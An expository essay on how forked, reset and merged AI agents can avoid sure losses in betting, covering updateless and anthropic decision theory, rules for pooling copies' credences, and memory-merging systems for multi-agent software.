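An agent that picks its ex ante optimal policy at the start, and follows it in every copy and after every reset, can't suffer a sure loss. A policy with a sure loss loses money in every outcome, so its expected value is negative whatever probabilities the agent gives those outcomes. Refusing every offer has an expected value of zero, and the optimal policy's is at least as high, so the optimal policy can't have a sure loss.

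This argument doesn't depend on beliefs about self-location, so it holds for both halfers and thirders. Planning ahead also handles the cases that defeated them. In the colored rooms that Conitzer devised against EDT, Beauty's best plan on Sunday is to buy bet 1, which is worth $1 on average, and to refuse bet 2 in both rooms. When a counterparty asks two copies for $1 each, the best plan is for neither to pay. In the round trip across a reset, an agent planning at the checkpoint can see that the offer to buy its ticket for 50 cents will come only after good news, when the ticket is worth 90 cents, so it plans to refuse.

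Any policy worth at least zero before the fork is safe for the same reason, so the agent doesn't need the best policy, which can be very hard to compute. A developer can get this protection by discarding every candidate policy that is worth less than refusing every offer.

### What the agent must know about the offers

Choosing the best policy in advance is guaranteed to avoid a sure loss only if the agent can refuse every trade for free. If an exchange charges an agent $1 a day whether or not it trades, and no trade on offer is worth making, the best policy still loses $1 for certain. An agent that is required to quote prices can still avoid a sure loss. In Sleeping Beauty, an agent that quotes 50 cents for a $1 ticket on tails on Sunday and two thirds of a dollar at each waking has no sure loss, whichever side the counterparty takes.

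The agent also has to know which offers might come and what they depend on. Suppose its developer assumes that customers who arrive after a reset are equally likely to buy or sell, whatever the agent knew before. On that assumption, 50 cents is a fair price for the restored agent to trade at, and a counterparty who remembers the earlier trade is sure to make 40 cents. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, study agents that learn from a wrong model and can bet after each discovery. They give Dutch book arguments against two forms of this error, in which the agent willingly accepts a series of bets that loses money in every possible state of the world, either for certain or on average under the true probabilities of the discoveries.

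An agent that gives the right pattern some probability can still be exploited. The agent that thought one trader in four would remember its last trade broke even overall, but it lost an average of 30 cents to each trader who remembered. The argument rules out a loss only across all the outcomes the planner considered, taken together, so a counterparty who knows which outcome is actual may still have a guaranteed profit.

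Some offers will be unforeseen. Foo and Schipper (2025) extend a basic theorem about strategies to games in which players can become aware of new actions as they play, and point out that in such games a player can choose only part of a strategy beforehand. A developer can fill the gap by having the agent refuse by default any offer that isn't on the list. The anticipated bets then settle as planned, and the agent only misses possible gains from the offers it refuses, unless refusing itself costs money.

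### What the copies care about

The argument compares policies by a single total, so it assumes that every copy wants that total to be high. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) shows how much depends on this assumption. Armstrong sets aside what Beauty should believe on waking and asks only how much she should pay for a ticket, offered at every waking, that pays $1 on tails. He uses the probabilities everyone agrees on, one half for each side of the coin.

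Suppose she pays *x* dollars each time. If she wants the highest total, she counts a loss of *x* after heads and a gain of 2(1 − *x*) after tails. These average 1 − 1.5*x*, which is positive up to about 67 cents. If she has the same beliefs but cares about the average result per copy, she counts the gain after tails as 1 − *x*, and her limit is 50 cents.

If an agent averages over Ω other people as well as its copies, two copies out of 2 + Ω people gain after tails, and one out of 1 + Ω loses after heads. The most it will pay is then 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) dollars, which rises from 50 cents when Ω is 0 towards about 67 cents as Ω grows.

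Selfish copies are harder to handle because there are two ways to be selfish. Armstrong labels the two copies Beauty and Snow White. Both wake after tails, but only one wakes after heads, and each is equally likely to be that one. A copy might value only what happens to the one labelled Beauty, and so not care about a loss that falls on Snow White after heads. Or she might identify with whichever copy wakes after heads.

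| What a copy cares about | Highest price for a $1 ticket on tails |
|---|---|
| The total for all copies, or a cause such as shareholder value | $0.67 |
| The average per copy | $0.50 |
| The average over the copies and ten other people | $0.65 |
| Its own gain, counting heads only if its own label wakes | $0.67 |
| Its own gain, counting heads whichever label wakes | $0.50 |

Armstrong derives the first three rows from a principle of consistency over time. An agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its later self doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences, since each wants the winnings for itself, so he needs a further principle for them. It requires agents to make the same decisions in two situations that offer the same possible combinations of choices and the same payoffs to each agent.

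He concludes that the betting arguments of Hitchcock and Briggs rest on an unstated assumption about how far the copies value one another. This is a fair criticism of those arguments as guides to belief. It also points to a practical danger for an owner, because copies can follow the policy that is best for them while the owner suffers a sure loss. Copies that care about their average result will pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on heads, so they accept all of Hitchcock's bets and lose $5 of the owner's money however the coin lands. By their own measure, they lose $5 after heads but gain $5 after tails ($15 from Sunday's bet, less an average loss of $10).

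An owner can avoid this by having every copy maximize the balance of the account. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that designers of AI systems have to specify where one agent ends and the next begins, and what each is trying to maximize. But if the copies work for different customers, they may have no common total to maximize, and Christensen's point about two people who bet against each other applies in full.

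Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* extends this reasoning to copies that aren't quite identical. He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents might make, such as "we will both choose the same". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. For example, two identical agents who share a belief about their choices will reason identically and choose alike, even if they believe they will choose differently. Only the belief that they will choose the same is therefore self-confirming. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would also accept it, then maximizes its expected payoff given that linking.

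For example, suppose each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's color enough to value the ticket at 5 cents above face value. The copies can safely assume they will make the same decision if the price is below 67 cents or above 72. The assumption would fail just above 67 cents, because a copy that liked the color would buy and one that didn't would refuse. Armstrong leaves open how agents should divide the gains when they disagree about which linking to adopt.

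### Updateless choice

In a related proposal, the agent keeps choosing by its original plan after it learns new information. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. Any other program that runs S on X will get the same Y. So the agent finds where each program it cares about runs S on X, and chooses the output that gives the best overall result across those programs. People later called this *updateless decision theory*, because the agent keeps considering possibilities that its observations rule out.

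Choosing a policy in advance usually leads to the same actions as conditioning on the evidence as it arrives. In one of Wei Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colors of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up. The best policy gives red a probability equal to the share of red balls left, which is the same probability the agent would get by conditioning on the earlier draws.

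The two differ in *counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 if the predictions are perfect, and it beats refusing if they are right more than 50.5% of the time. But an agent that has just seen heads gets nothing for its $100. An updateless agent pays anyway. CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, although both would have agreed to pay before the toss, as *Updateless Decision Theory* explains.

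Forks work the same way. *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes the idea for Sleeping Beauty as "You're all your copies at once". Beauty asks what would happen if every waking with this input led to the same purchase, rather than what day it is. If she wants the highest total, she arrives at Armstrong's price of 67 cents.

In the original version, Wei Dai assumed that choosing the best output for the current input would also produce the best overall strategy, but later found an apparent counterexample, as *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* recounts. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, earn $1 if one presses A and the other presses B. Neither copy can tell which output is best for its own input without knowing what the program returns for the other input, so both may choose A. The revised version, which McAllister (2011) states formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, calculates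 the expected value of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at the input. It then picks the best mapping and returns that mapping's output for the actual input. Both copies do the same calculation, so they pick the same mapping, such as "A for 1, B for 2", and press different buttons.

### Reaching the same policy from inside

An agent that reasons only from its present position can sometimes reach the same policy. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer analyzed when this happens. If the only other deciders are exact copies, their answer for CDT thirders is the slope test for CDT equilibria described earlier, which Cooper and colleagues restate.

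*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) gives two conditions for the matching result for EDT agents who follow the Halfer Rule. First, other agents must act exactly as the agent does if and only if they have exactly the same information. Second, the agent must care about the other agents' payoffs as much as its own. Conitzer's colored rooms example violates the first condition because Beauty acts the same way in two rooms that she can tell apart. The second condition fails when copies care only about their own payoffs.

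Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent can also reach the best plan when something merely predicts it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone. A CDT agent normally takes both, since the contents are already fixed. But suppose the agent assigns probability ½ to being a simulation that the predictor is running. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it isn't. The expected gain from taking one box instead of two is therefore ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

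Halfers and thirders disagree again when the predictor is less accurate. A predictor that is right 75% of the time behaves as if it tossed a coin, filled the box at random after heads, and simulated the agent after tails. The agent acts once after heads and twice after tails, so a halfer assigns probability ¼ to being in a simulation and a thirder assigns ⅓. Cooper and colleagues use the thirder's rule. What they can prove depends on how the prediction changes with the agent's plan.

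| How the prediction depends on the agent's probabilities of acting | Beliefs that can lead CDT to the best plan |
|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | The predictor runs a fixed number of simulations |
| Any continuous function | A series of simulation models that fit better and better, with CDT plans that approach the best plan |
| Any differentiable function | Simulations whose number and effect vary with the plan, or a weighted credence with no explicit simulations |
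| A function with sudden jumps | In at least one case, no reasonable beliefs |

"Reasonable" here requires the agent to give nonzero credence to being any exact copy that has some chance of existing, and not to deny that its choice affects what that copy does. The agent must also give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. All the positive results require the simulations and the real agent to randomize independently.

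The beliefs look rather artificial. In a second version of the game between the twins Dorothea and Theodora, Dorothea's best plan is always to cooperate, and CDT endorses it under two of the paper's methods. In the worked calculations, one method gives Dorothea credence 2/3 that she is deciding for Theodora and the other gives 5/6, although nothing about Theodora differs between them. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, so the results don't show that an agent facing a predictor has evidence that it is a simulation. CDT may also accept much worse plans alongside the best one, as the first version of the game showed.

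A designer can give an agent such evidence by running simulations. Kovarik and colleagues study two agents that watch a simulation of their own encounter before they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. A single simulation doesn't help, because agents who have watched it know that they are real, and they defect. So the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device doesn't run another. By thirder reasoning, every pair of agents then has a 99% chance of being simulated.

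Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection, with the payoffs used earlier ($3 each for cooperating, $1 each for defecting, $4 for a lone defector). An agent that defects gains $1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, which costs the real agent $2. Cooperating is therefore better, provided the simulated agents care only about real money, which is again the assumption of a common total. The same setup can support extortion, in which one agent must accept being cheated at regular intervals.

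### A contract on the agent's own choice

Abram Demski argues that CDT agents are open to a sure loss without any forgetting, whenever CDT and EDT put different values on an act that the agent might perform. Take two copies in the same Prisoner's Dilemma. One of them thinks it is 50% likely to cooperate and that the other will match its choice 90% of the time. If it learned that it was going to cooperate, it would expect $2.70. CDT, which holds the other copy's choice fixed at a 50% chance of cooperation, values cooperating at $1.50. The counterparty makes two offers:

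1. Before the decision, it sells the copy a contract for 40 cents. If the copy cooperates, the contract pays its winnings minus $1.50 (and the copy owes the difference if that is negative). If the copy defects, the contract is void. The copy values it at ½ × $1.20 = 60 cents and buys it.
2. At the moment of decision, it offers 20 cents to buy the contract back. The copy now uses CDT's values. If it cooperates, it expects winnings of exactly $1.50, so the contract is worth nothing, and if it defects, the contract is void. It sells.

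The copy loses 20 cents whatever either copy does. Demski points out that the counterparty uses only numbers the agent also knows, and that the agent learns nothing between the two offers. He concludes that an agent's causal and evidential expectations ought to agree, not that EDT is right.

One objection is that a CDT agent knows it will defect, so it is certain the contract will be void and won't pay anything for it. Demski accepts that his argument covers only acts with nonzero probability just before the decision, but thinks realistic agents are rarely certain what they will do. The sums shrink as the act becomes less likely. With a 1% chance of cooperating, the contract is worth about 2.4 cents.

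Some learning programs try unlikely acts at random, but it isn't clear that this makes the argument work. If the agent intends to defect and sell the contract, but a random override makes it cooperate, it may not sell the contract, so its loss isn't certain. Demski answers that CDT still recommends the losing trades, even if the override sometimes prevents them.

Foresight is a better defense. An agent that expects to sell for 20 cents can see that buying for 40 will cost it 20, so a CDT agent won't buy. But foresight causes the loss in a case that Oesterheld and Conitzer published and Schwarz discusses. The agent can pay 20 cents to avoid a later offer. If it doesn't pay, it may buy one of two boxes for $1, and a reliable predictor has put $3 in each box that it expected the agent not to buy. At least one box has no more than a 50% chance of being the one the agent buys, so that box seems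 to hold at least $1.50 on average, and a CDT agent buys it. Because the agent can foresee that the box will probably be empty, it pays the 20 cents, although it could have refused everything for free. An EDT agent pays nothing and buys nothing, which is also the best plan made in advance.

Schwarz questions whether orthodox CDT has to value the boxes by the credences the agent held before it began to choose. The case also requires an agent that can't surprise the predictor. An agent that picked a box by tossing a coin the predictor couldn't foresee would gain 50 cents on average. If the agent is software, a counterparty with a copy of it and the state of its random number generator could foresee the toss.

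### When the plan costs a copy money

The agent that has seen heads in counterfactual mugging knows that paying will leave it $100 poorer. The difficulty is plainer in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see the million dollars before it chooses. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticizes a theory closely related to updateless choice because it requires the agent to leave the other $1,000 behind. He grants that agents who take one box usually end up richer. But an agent that can see the money is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and the theory treats what the agent sees as irrelevant.

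DiGiovanni raises the same objection about sure losses. Briggs's Dutch book against EDT thirders combines a bet on heads on Sunday with a bet on tails at each waking. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she commits to taking only the first bet. Otherwise, she finds the second bet attractive when she wakes and takes it. DiGiovanni sees no mistake in this, because Beauty is no longer deciding from Sunday's standpoint, so the combined loss gives her no reason to turn down a bet that now looks good.

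This resembles Hedden's view that rationality applies to one moment at a time, and it has the same limit when applied to software. DiGiovanni agrees that an agent with the chance to commit should use it, and a developer who writes an agent's policy has that chance. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to reconcile the two sides by treating the updateless recommendations as cooperation with one's past self rather than as an account of what is rational in the present. On that view, the agent that hands over $100 is right that it gains nothing by paying, but it pays because its earlier self's plan works only if later selves follow it.

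### Forks that nobody planned for, and the choice of starting point

A copy doesn't need to know that it is a copy to follow a good policy. If the developer knows that tails leads to two copies, it can tell the agent to pay no more than 67 cents for a ticket on tails. Problems arise when the developer doesn't know how the operator will run the agent.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator will start a second copy after tails. It then expects 1.5 copies on average after tails and one after heads, so it prices a ticket on heads at 1/2.5, or 40 cents. In fact the operator always starts the second copy, and the counterparty knows this.

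| | Heads | Tails, two copies | Tails, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fork: even-money bet on tails | −$0.70 | +$0.70 | +$0.70 |
| Each copy: ticket on heads for $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.80 | −$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | +$0.30 |

These bets are fair by the developer's probabilities, and in one outcome the agent gains 30 cents. That outcome never happens, so the owner loses 10 cents every time. The operator could have prevented this by telling the developer how it runs the agent or by limiting the number of copies.

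There may also be no earlier agent to do the planning. In one version of Sleeping Beauty, nobody exists until a machine creates one or two people after the coin toss. Armstrong argues that they should act as if an original Beauty had existed and made a plan, since how a problem arose shouldn't affect the right choice. A commenter on Wei Dai's post instead proposes the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent imagines that its creator had time to write down the best output for every possible input, and looks up the output for the input it received.

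But the creator's standpoint depends on when the creator wrote the policy. Suppose one developer writes an agent's policy the day before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, and another writes an otherwise identical agent's policy the day after, knowing that the coin landed heads. The first agent hands over $100 and the second refuses, although both now have the same information. Cooper and colleagues note a similar problem for CDT. If a predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent that plans at any later time will still take both boxes. The same would be true of a CDT software agent that plans at a later checkpoint, if the predictor copied its weights at release.

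These differences affect how much the agent earns, but an agent that plans before the first bet and the first fork still avoids a sure loss. A policy that loses money in every outcome has a negative expected value whatever probabilities the agent assigns, so the agent won't choose it. An agent that plans later may face a sure loss. If Beauty has already bought bet 1 and uses EDT to choose her policy only when she wakes in the white room, she will accept bet 2 in both colored rooms and is again certain to lose $2.

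## Merging copies without counting evidence twice

A policy chosen before a fork should also cover how the copies are merged. Ideally, the merged agent has the credences of a single agent that saw everything the copies saw. The operator can achieve this by having one agent condition on all the evidence. But sometimes the copies report only their conclusions, because their transcripts are too long to combine or no longer exist. A rule for combining those conclusions must avoid counting the evidence from before the fork more than once, since all the copies share it.

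Suppose a purchasing agent gives odds of 3 to 1 (a credence of 0.75) that a supplier will deliver on time. Its operator forks it into two copies, and each checks a different source. Each source gives a favorable signal with probability 2/3 if the supplier will be on time and 1/3 if it will be late, so a favorable signal doubles the odds and an unfavorable one halves them. The two sources err independently. If both signals are favorable, each copy reports odds of 6 to 1, and the correct combined odds are 12 to 1. Multiplying the two reports gives 36 to 1 because it counts the original 3 to 1 twice.

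The table compares conditioning with three ways of combining the copies' reports. Averaging log-odds, also called *geometric pooling*, means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root.

| Signals | Probability | Conditioning on both | Multiplying odds | Averaging credences | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favorable | 13/36 | 0.923 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| One of each | 16/36 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.750 |
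| Both unfavorable | 7/36 | 0.429 | 0.692 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Expected merged credence | | 0.750 | 0.886 | 0.750 | 0.760 |

### Bets against the merging rule

An agent that multiplies odds has a credence of 0.75 that the goods will arrive on time, and it expects that credence to be 0.886 after the merge. A counterparty can exploit this gap with the bets that Reason and colleagues describe, using a ticket that pays $1 if the goods arrive on time and a contract on the ticket's price after the merge. The agent loses 13.6 cents whatever the signals were and whether or not the goods arrive on time.

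Multiplying the copies' odds can cause an error even if the copies learn nothing after the fork. If two copies with odds of 3 to 1 merge immediately, the merged agent has odds of 9 to 1. It will then pay 90 cents for a ticket that it sold for 75 cents before the fork, where the ticket pays $1 if the claim is true. With ten copies, the odds become 59,049 to 1. If the agent doubts a claim, multiplying makes it doubt the claim too much, turning odds of 1 to 3 into 1 to 9. Multiplying is correct if the odds at the fork are even, so a developer who tests the rule only on such claims won't notice the problem.

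Averaging credences keeps the expected credence at 0.75, which defeats this book. But after two favorable signals, the merged agent's credence is 0.857, while conditioning gives 0.923, so the Lewis and Teller bets work against it. Before the fork, the counterparty sells the agent a bet on punctual delivery for 92.3 cents, refunded unless both signals are favorable. It also sells the agent a side bet for 2.4 cents that pays 6.6 cents if both are favorable. If both are favorable, the counterparty then buys a ticket from the merged agent for 85.7 cents.

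| Result in cents | Both favorable, on time | Both favorable, late | Any other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | +7.7 | −92.3 | 0 |
| Side bet | +4.2 | +4.2 | −2.4 |
| Sale after the merge | −14.3 | +85.7 | no trade |
| Total | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

The counterparty can make similar bets on the other two rows of the earlier table. The row with two unfavorable signals is worth 3.3 cents to it, because averaging leaves the merged credence much too high. The row with one favorable and one unfavorable signal is worth 1 cent. If it makes all three sets of bets together, it gains 6.7 cents for certain.

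### Dividing out the shared part

A merge can avoid counting shared evidence twice by multiplying the two copies' odds and dividing by their odds at the fork. If both copies report odds of 6 and had odds of 3 at the fork, the merged odds are 6 × 6 ÷ 3 = 12. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive this for two reports in *Every pooling rule has its world*, and Dietrich and List (2014) show in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that with *n* reports the shared prior must be divided out *n* − 1 times. Alternatively, each copy can report only how much its odds have changed since the fork. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) similarly recommends that robots pooling measurements exchange only new information, where possible, instead of their full estimates.

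Either way, whoever merges the copies needs to know the agent's credence at the fork. Forked copies do start from the same credence, whereas a common starting point for people is usually an idealization. If nobody recorded the credence, the operator can restart the checkpoint and ask the agent.

Repeated forks require merging in stages. Suppose the prior odds are 3 to 1 and each favorable signal doubles them. Copy A sees one favorable signal and reports 6 to 1. Copy B also sees one, then forks into B1 and B2, which each see another and report 12 to 1. There were four favorable signals, so the correct odds are 3 × 16 = 48 to 1. Multiplying all three reports and dividing by the prior odds twice gives 96 to 1, because B's first signal counts twice. The operator should merge B1 and B2 first, dividing by the 6 to 1 they share (12 × 12 ÷ 6 = 24), and then merge the result with A (24 × 6 ÷ 3 = 48).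 Dietrich and List note that evidence shared by only some members of a group requires a step-by-step construction of this kind.

Copies can also see the same evidence after the fork. If both read the same favorable report, the correct odds are 6 to 1, but dividing out the odds held at the fork still counts the report twice and gives 12 to 1. An agent that thinks there is a 25% chance that both copies read the same report should settle on 9 to 1. Checking the transcripts is better, since they normally record what each copy opened.

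### Covariance intersection

Engineers face the same problem when robots or sensors exchange estimates without knowing how much data they have in common. A standard solution is *covariance intersection*. Suppose two estimates of a quantity are *a* and *b*, with variances *A* and *B*. If their errors were independent, the combined variance *V* would satisfy 1/*V* = 1/*A* + 1/*B*. Covariance intersection chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and uses

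1/*V* = *w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*B*,

with a combined estimate of *V* × (*wa*/*A* + (1 − *w*)*b*/*B*). In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), both estimates have a variance of 1. Assuming independence gives 0.5, which would be unjustified if both contained exactly the same error. Covariance intersection keeps the variance at 1.

For a single quantity, the method gives the smallest variance when it keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other. It is more useful when the copies know different things. Suppose one copy's estimates have a variance of 1 for a price and 4 for a delivery time, and the other's have the reverse. With *w* = ½, the combined variance is 1.6 for each quantity, or 3.2 in total, compared with 5 for either copy alone. If the errors were independent, the total could be as low as 1.6.

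*State Estimation* (2026) notes that the method never understates uncertainty, whatever *w* is, but is pessimistic because it treats all the data as fully correlated. The guarantee assumes that the original estimates don't understate their own uncertainty. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes research on wholly unknown correlation as mature and research on various cases of partial knowledge as active. Forked agents are usually a case of partial knowledge, since their operator knows what they shared at the fork but may not know what they both read later.

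The equivalent for credences is a weighted average of log-odds. Because the weights add up to one, the original odds of 3 to 1 count only once, but two favorable signals also count as one, giving 6 to 1. This cautious method still allows a Dutch book. If an agent knows its signals are independent but averages log-odds anyway, it expects a merged credence of 0.760, so a counterparty can make a guaranteed profit of about 1 cent from it.

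### Which rules agree with conditioning

Dietrich and List judge pooling rules by whether the final credence depends on news arriving before or after the merge. Suppose one copy reports odds of 6 to 1, the other reports 1.5 to 1, and a piece of news doubles the odds. The table gives the final credence for each order.

| Rule | Merge, then learn the news | Both copies learn it, then merge | Only the first copy learns it, then merge |
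|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging credences | 0.843 | 0.837 | 0.762 |
| Averaging log-odds | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.809 |
| Multiplying odds, then dividing by 3 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.857 |

A pooling rule is *externally Bayesian* if it gives the same result whether everyone learns the news before pooling or the group learns it afterwards. Geometric pooling has this property, but *Combining Evidence* (2022) explains that averaging credences has it only if one member gets all the weight. A rule is *individualwise Bayesian* if it gives the same result whether only one member learns the news before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules have this property. These rules multiply the members' probabilities together and apply a fixed correcting factor. For forked copies, the correction is to divide by the odds at the fork.

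Dietrich and List conclude that geometric pooling suits opinions based on the same information, while multiplicative pooling suits opinions based on separate private information plus a fixed shared background. Copies that have investigated different things since the fork fit the multiplicative case. Dietrich and List think averaging credences can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a way to respect evidence. Tammet and colleagues find one use for averaging, when each report is right under a different reading of the question. For example, if one copy took "Cambridge" to mean the English city and the other took it to mean the city in Massachusetts, an average weighted by the probability of each reading is correct.

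A developer can't tell the uncorrected rules apart by checking yes-or-no answers, because averaging credences, averaging log-odds and multiplying odds always give results on the same side of ½, as Tammet and colleagues prove. After two unfavorable signals, all three rules put the probability that the supplier will be on time above ½, while conditioning gives 0.429. The three rules do produce different prices, which are what a counterparty trades on.

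If each copy has had further training since the fork, an operator could also merge them by averaging their weights. In a simple model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of its inputs, this also averages the log-odds, but in a neural network it isn't guaranteed to. Suppose a tiny network's log-odds are the product of two weights. A copy with weights 1 and 2 and a copy with weights −1 and −2 both have log-odds of 2, a credence of 0.88. Their averaged weights are both zero, which gives a credence of 0.5. Copies from one checkpoint start with identical weights and may not drift this far apart, but even a perfect average of their log-odds would count two independent signals as one.

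### Copying oneself after winning the lottery

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) asks whether an agent can change what it should expect just by copying itself. A program buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and suspends itself before the draw. If it wins, its software wakes a trillion copies for ten seconds, long enough to see the win, and then merges them. If it loses, only one copy wakes. If every copy counts equally, the program should be almost certain it will see a win when it next wakes.

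To turn this into a question about prices, suppose the copies don't see the result until after they merge. While they are running, a thirder's odds of having won are about 1,000 to 1, because a trillion copies times a one-in-a-billion chance is 1,000. A halfer's credence doesn't change. The credence after the merge depends on how the agent passes on its beliefs.

| Rule | Before the draw | While the copies run | After the merge |
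|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the credence among the copies, then add the shares up | One in a billion | One in a billion | One in a billion |
| Count the copies that exist at each moment | One in a billion | 0.999 | One in a billion |
| Give each copy the full credence, then add them up | One in a billion | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Under the last rule, copying and merging permanently change the agent's expectations, and a counterparty can easily exploit this. Before the draw, the counterparty buys a ticket that pays $1 on a win from the agent for almost nothing. After the merge, it sells one back for 99.9 cents. As in Draper and Pust's Dutch book, the agent makes each bet only once.

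Counting the copies at each moment, as a thirder does, is safe if every copy's bet settles separately. If a trillion copies each pay 99.8 cents for a $1 ticket, they make $2 billion after a win, which balances the small loss they would almost certainly suffer. But if the exchange treats identical orders from one account as duplicates and fills only one, a win brings in just 0.2 cents, and an agent that also sold a ticket before the draw loses 99.8 cents whether the ticket wins or loses. So the thirder's price is right only if the copies' holdings are added together when they merge.

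Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen, which is the thirder's pattern. Yudkowsky objects that this breaks the rules of probability, since a copy that has seen the win is certain that it will still have won ten seconds later. Denying that extra copies add weight may not help, because each copy could look at a slightly different scene and forget the difference before merging. He notes that quantum branching avoids the problem by preserving total weight through every split and merge, but he doesn't see how to write similar rules for computer processors. Credences do keep the same total if they are divided among the copies at a split and added up at a merge.

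In the LessWrong discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, one commenter argues that creatures that evolved to split and merge routinely would price a side bet at the ordinary lottery odds, because splitting and merging give them no information. Wei Dai replied that an updateless agent doesn't need a probability for what it will experience next. It would look at how the bets settle, and would pay up to 99.9 cents if every copy's order counts and almost nothing if duplicate orders count only once.

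### Systems that merge agents' memories

Current software mostly merges statements rather than credences. In *MELD*, a protocol from Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026), an agent compares each claim it receives with the claims it already holds. It adds new claims, merges restatements, links related claims, records contradictions without resolving them, and rejects outdated claims. The protocol uses exact matching, a measure of similarity in meaning, and a language model trained to detect contradictions.

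MELD's decisions about which statements to merge were tested on 104 pairs written for the purpose. Of the 78 pairs that should have stayed separate, MELD merged one (1.3%). Without the contradiction check, it merged seven. MELD also failed to merge about 23% of the pairs that stated the same fact in two ways. An agent that finds both versions in its memory may mistake them for separate sources and count the evidence twice. MELD doesn't yet check whether two claims rest on the same evidence, which an operator needs to know to combine credences correctly.

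MELD also aims to give every agent the same record of which claims are still in force. It succeeded in all 30 trials that cut and then restored the connection between agents, while a rule that keeps the latest update succeeded in 11. *StateFuse* (2026), a memory system for agents that branch, also preserves conflicting claims. In its tests, memories that reduced a conflict to one value did materially worse than those that kept both values.

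Conflicts can also disappear before they reach the shared memory. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical contradictions in collections of legal documents and asked agents to report problems. In one condition, a single agent did everything. In another, a lead agent had to rely on workers, which were separate runs with their own contexts. The lead and workers all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

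The workers found both halves of a contradiction 68.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the single agent, but the final reports based on their work flagged fewer contradictions (13.2% compared with 16.2%). When workers found both halves, they passed both on only 35.2% of the time. When different workers read the two halves, the final report flagged 10.0% of the contradictions, compared with 18.9% for a single agent on the same ones. When one worker read both halves, the final report flagged 34.2%, compared with 22.5% for the single agent. A merged agent may therefore be confident only because it did not receive both sides of a disagreement.

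### When copies make the same mistakes

Copies that read entirely different documents still interpret them with the same weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that makes every source look favorable. One favorable reading then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, instead of the 2 it would if the flaw were ruled out. Two favorable readings multiply the odds by 2.5 and three by 2.75, but ten out of ten multiply them by only 1.16. Ten independent sources would rarely all be favorable even if the supplier were going to be on time, so unanimity is mostly evidence of the flaw. The odds should rise from 3 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1, whereas a merge that divided out the credence at the fork but otherwise assumed independence would raise them to 3,072 to 1.

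Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much copies of one model share errors, using 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that require a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model to the same question typically had a correlation of 0.906. *N* answers with correlation ρ are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent answers, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

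Three rounds of debate between the copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged, which made their agreement more misleading. An agent that based its confidence on that spread would give far too narrow a range. This exposes its owner to an expected loss but not a guaranteed one, because a consistent mistake can still obey the probability axioms. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the leading models.

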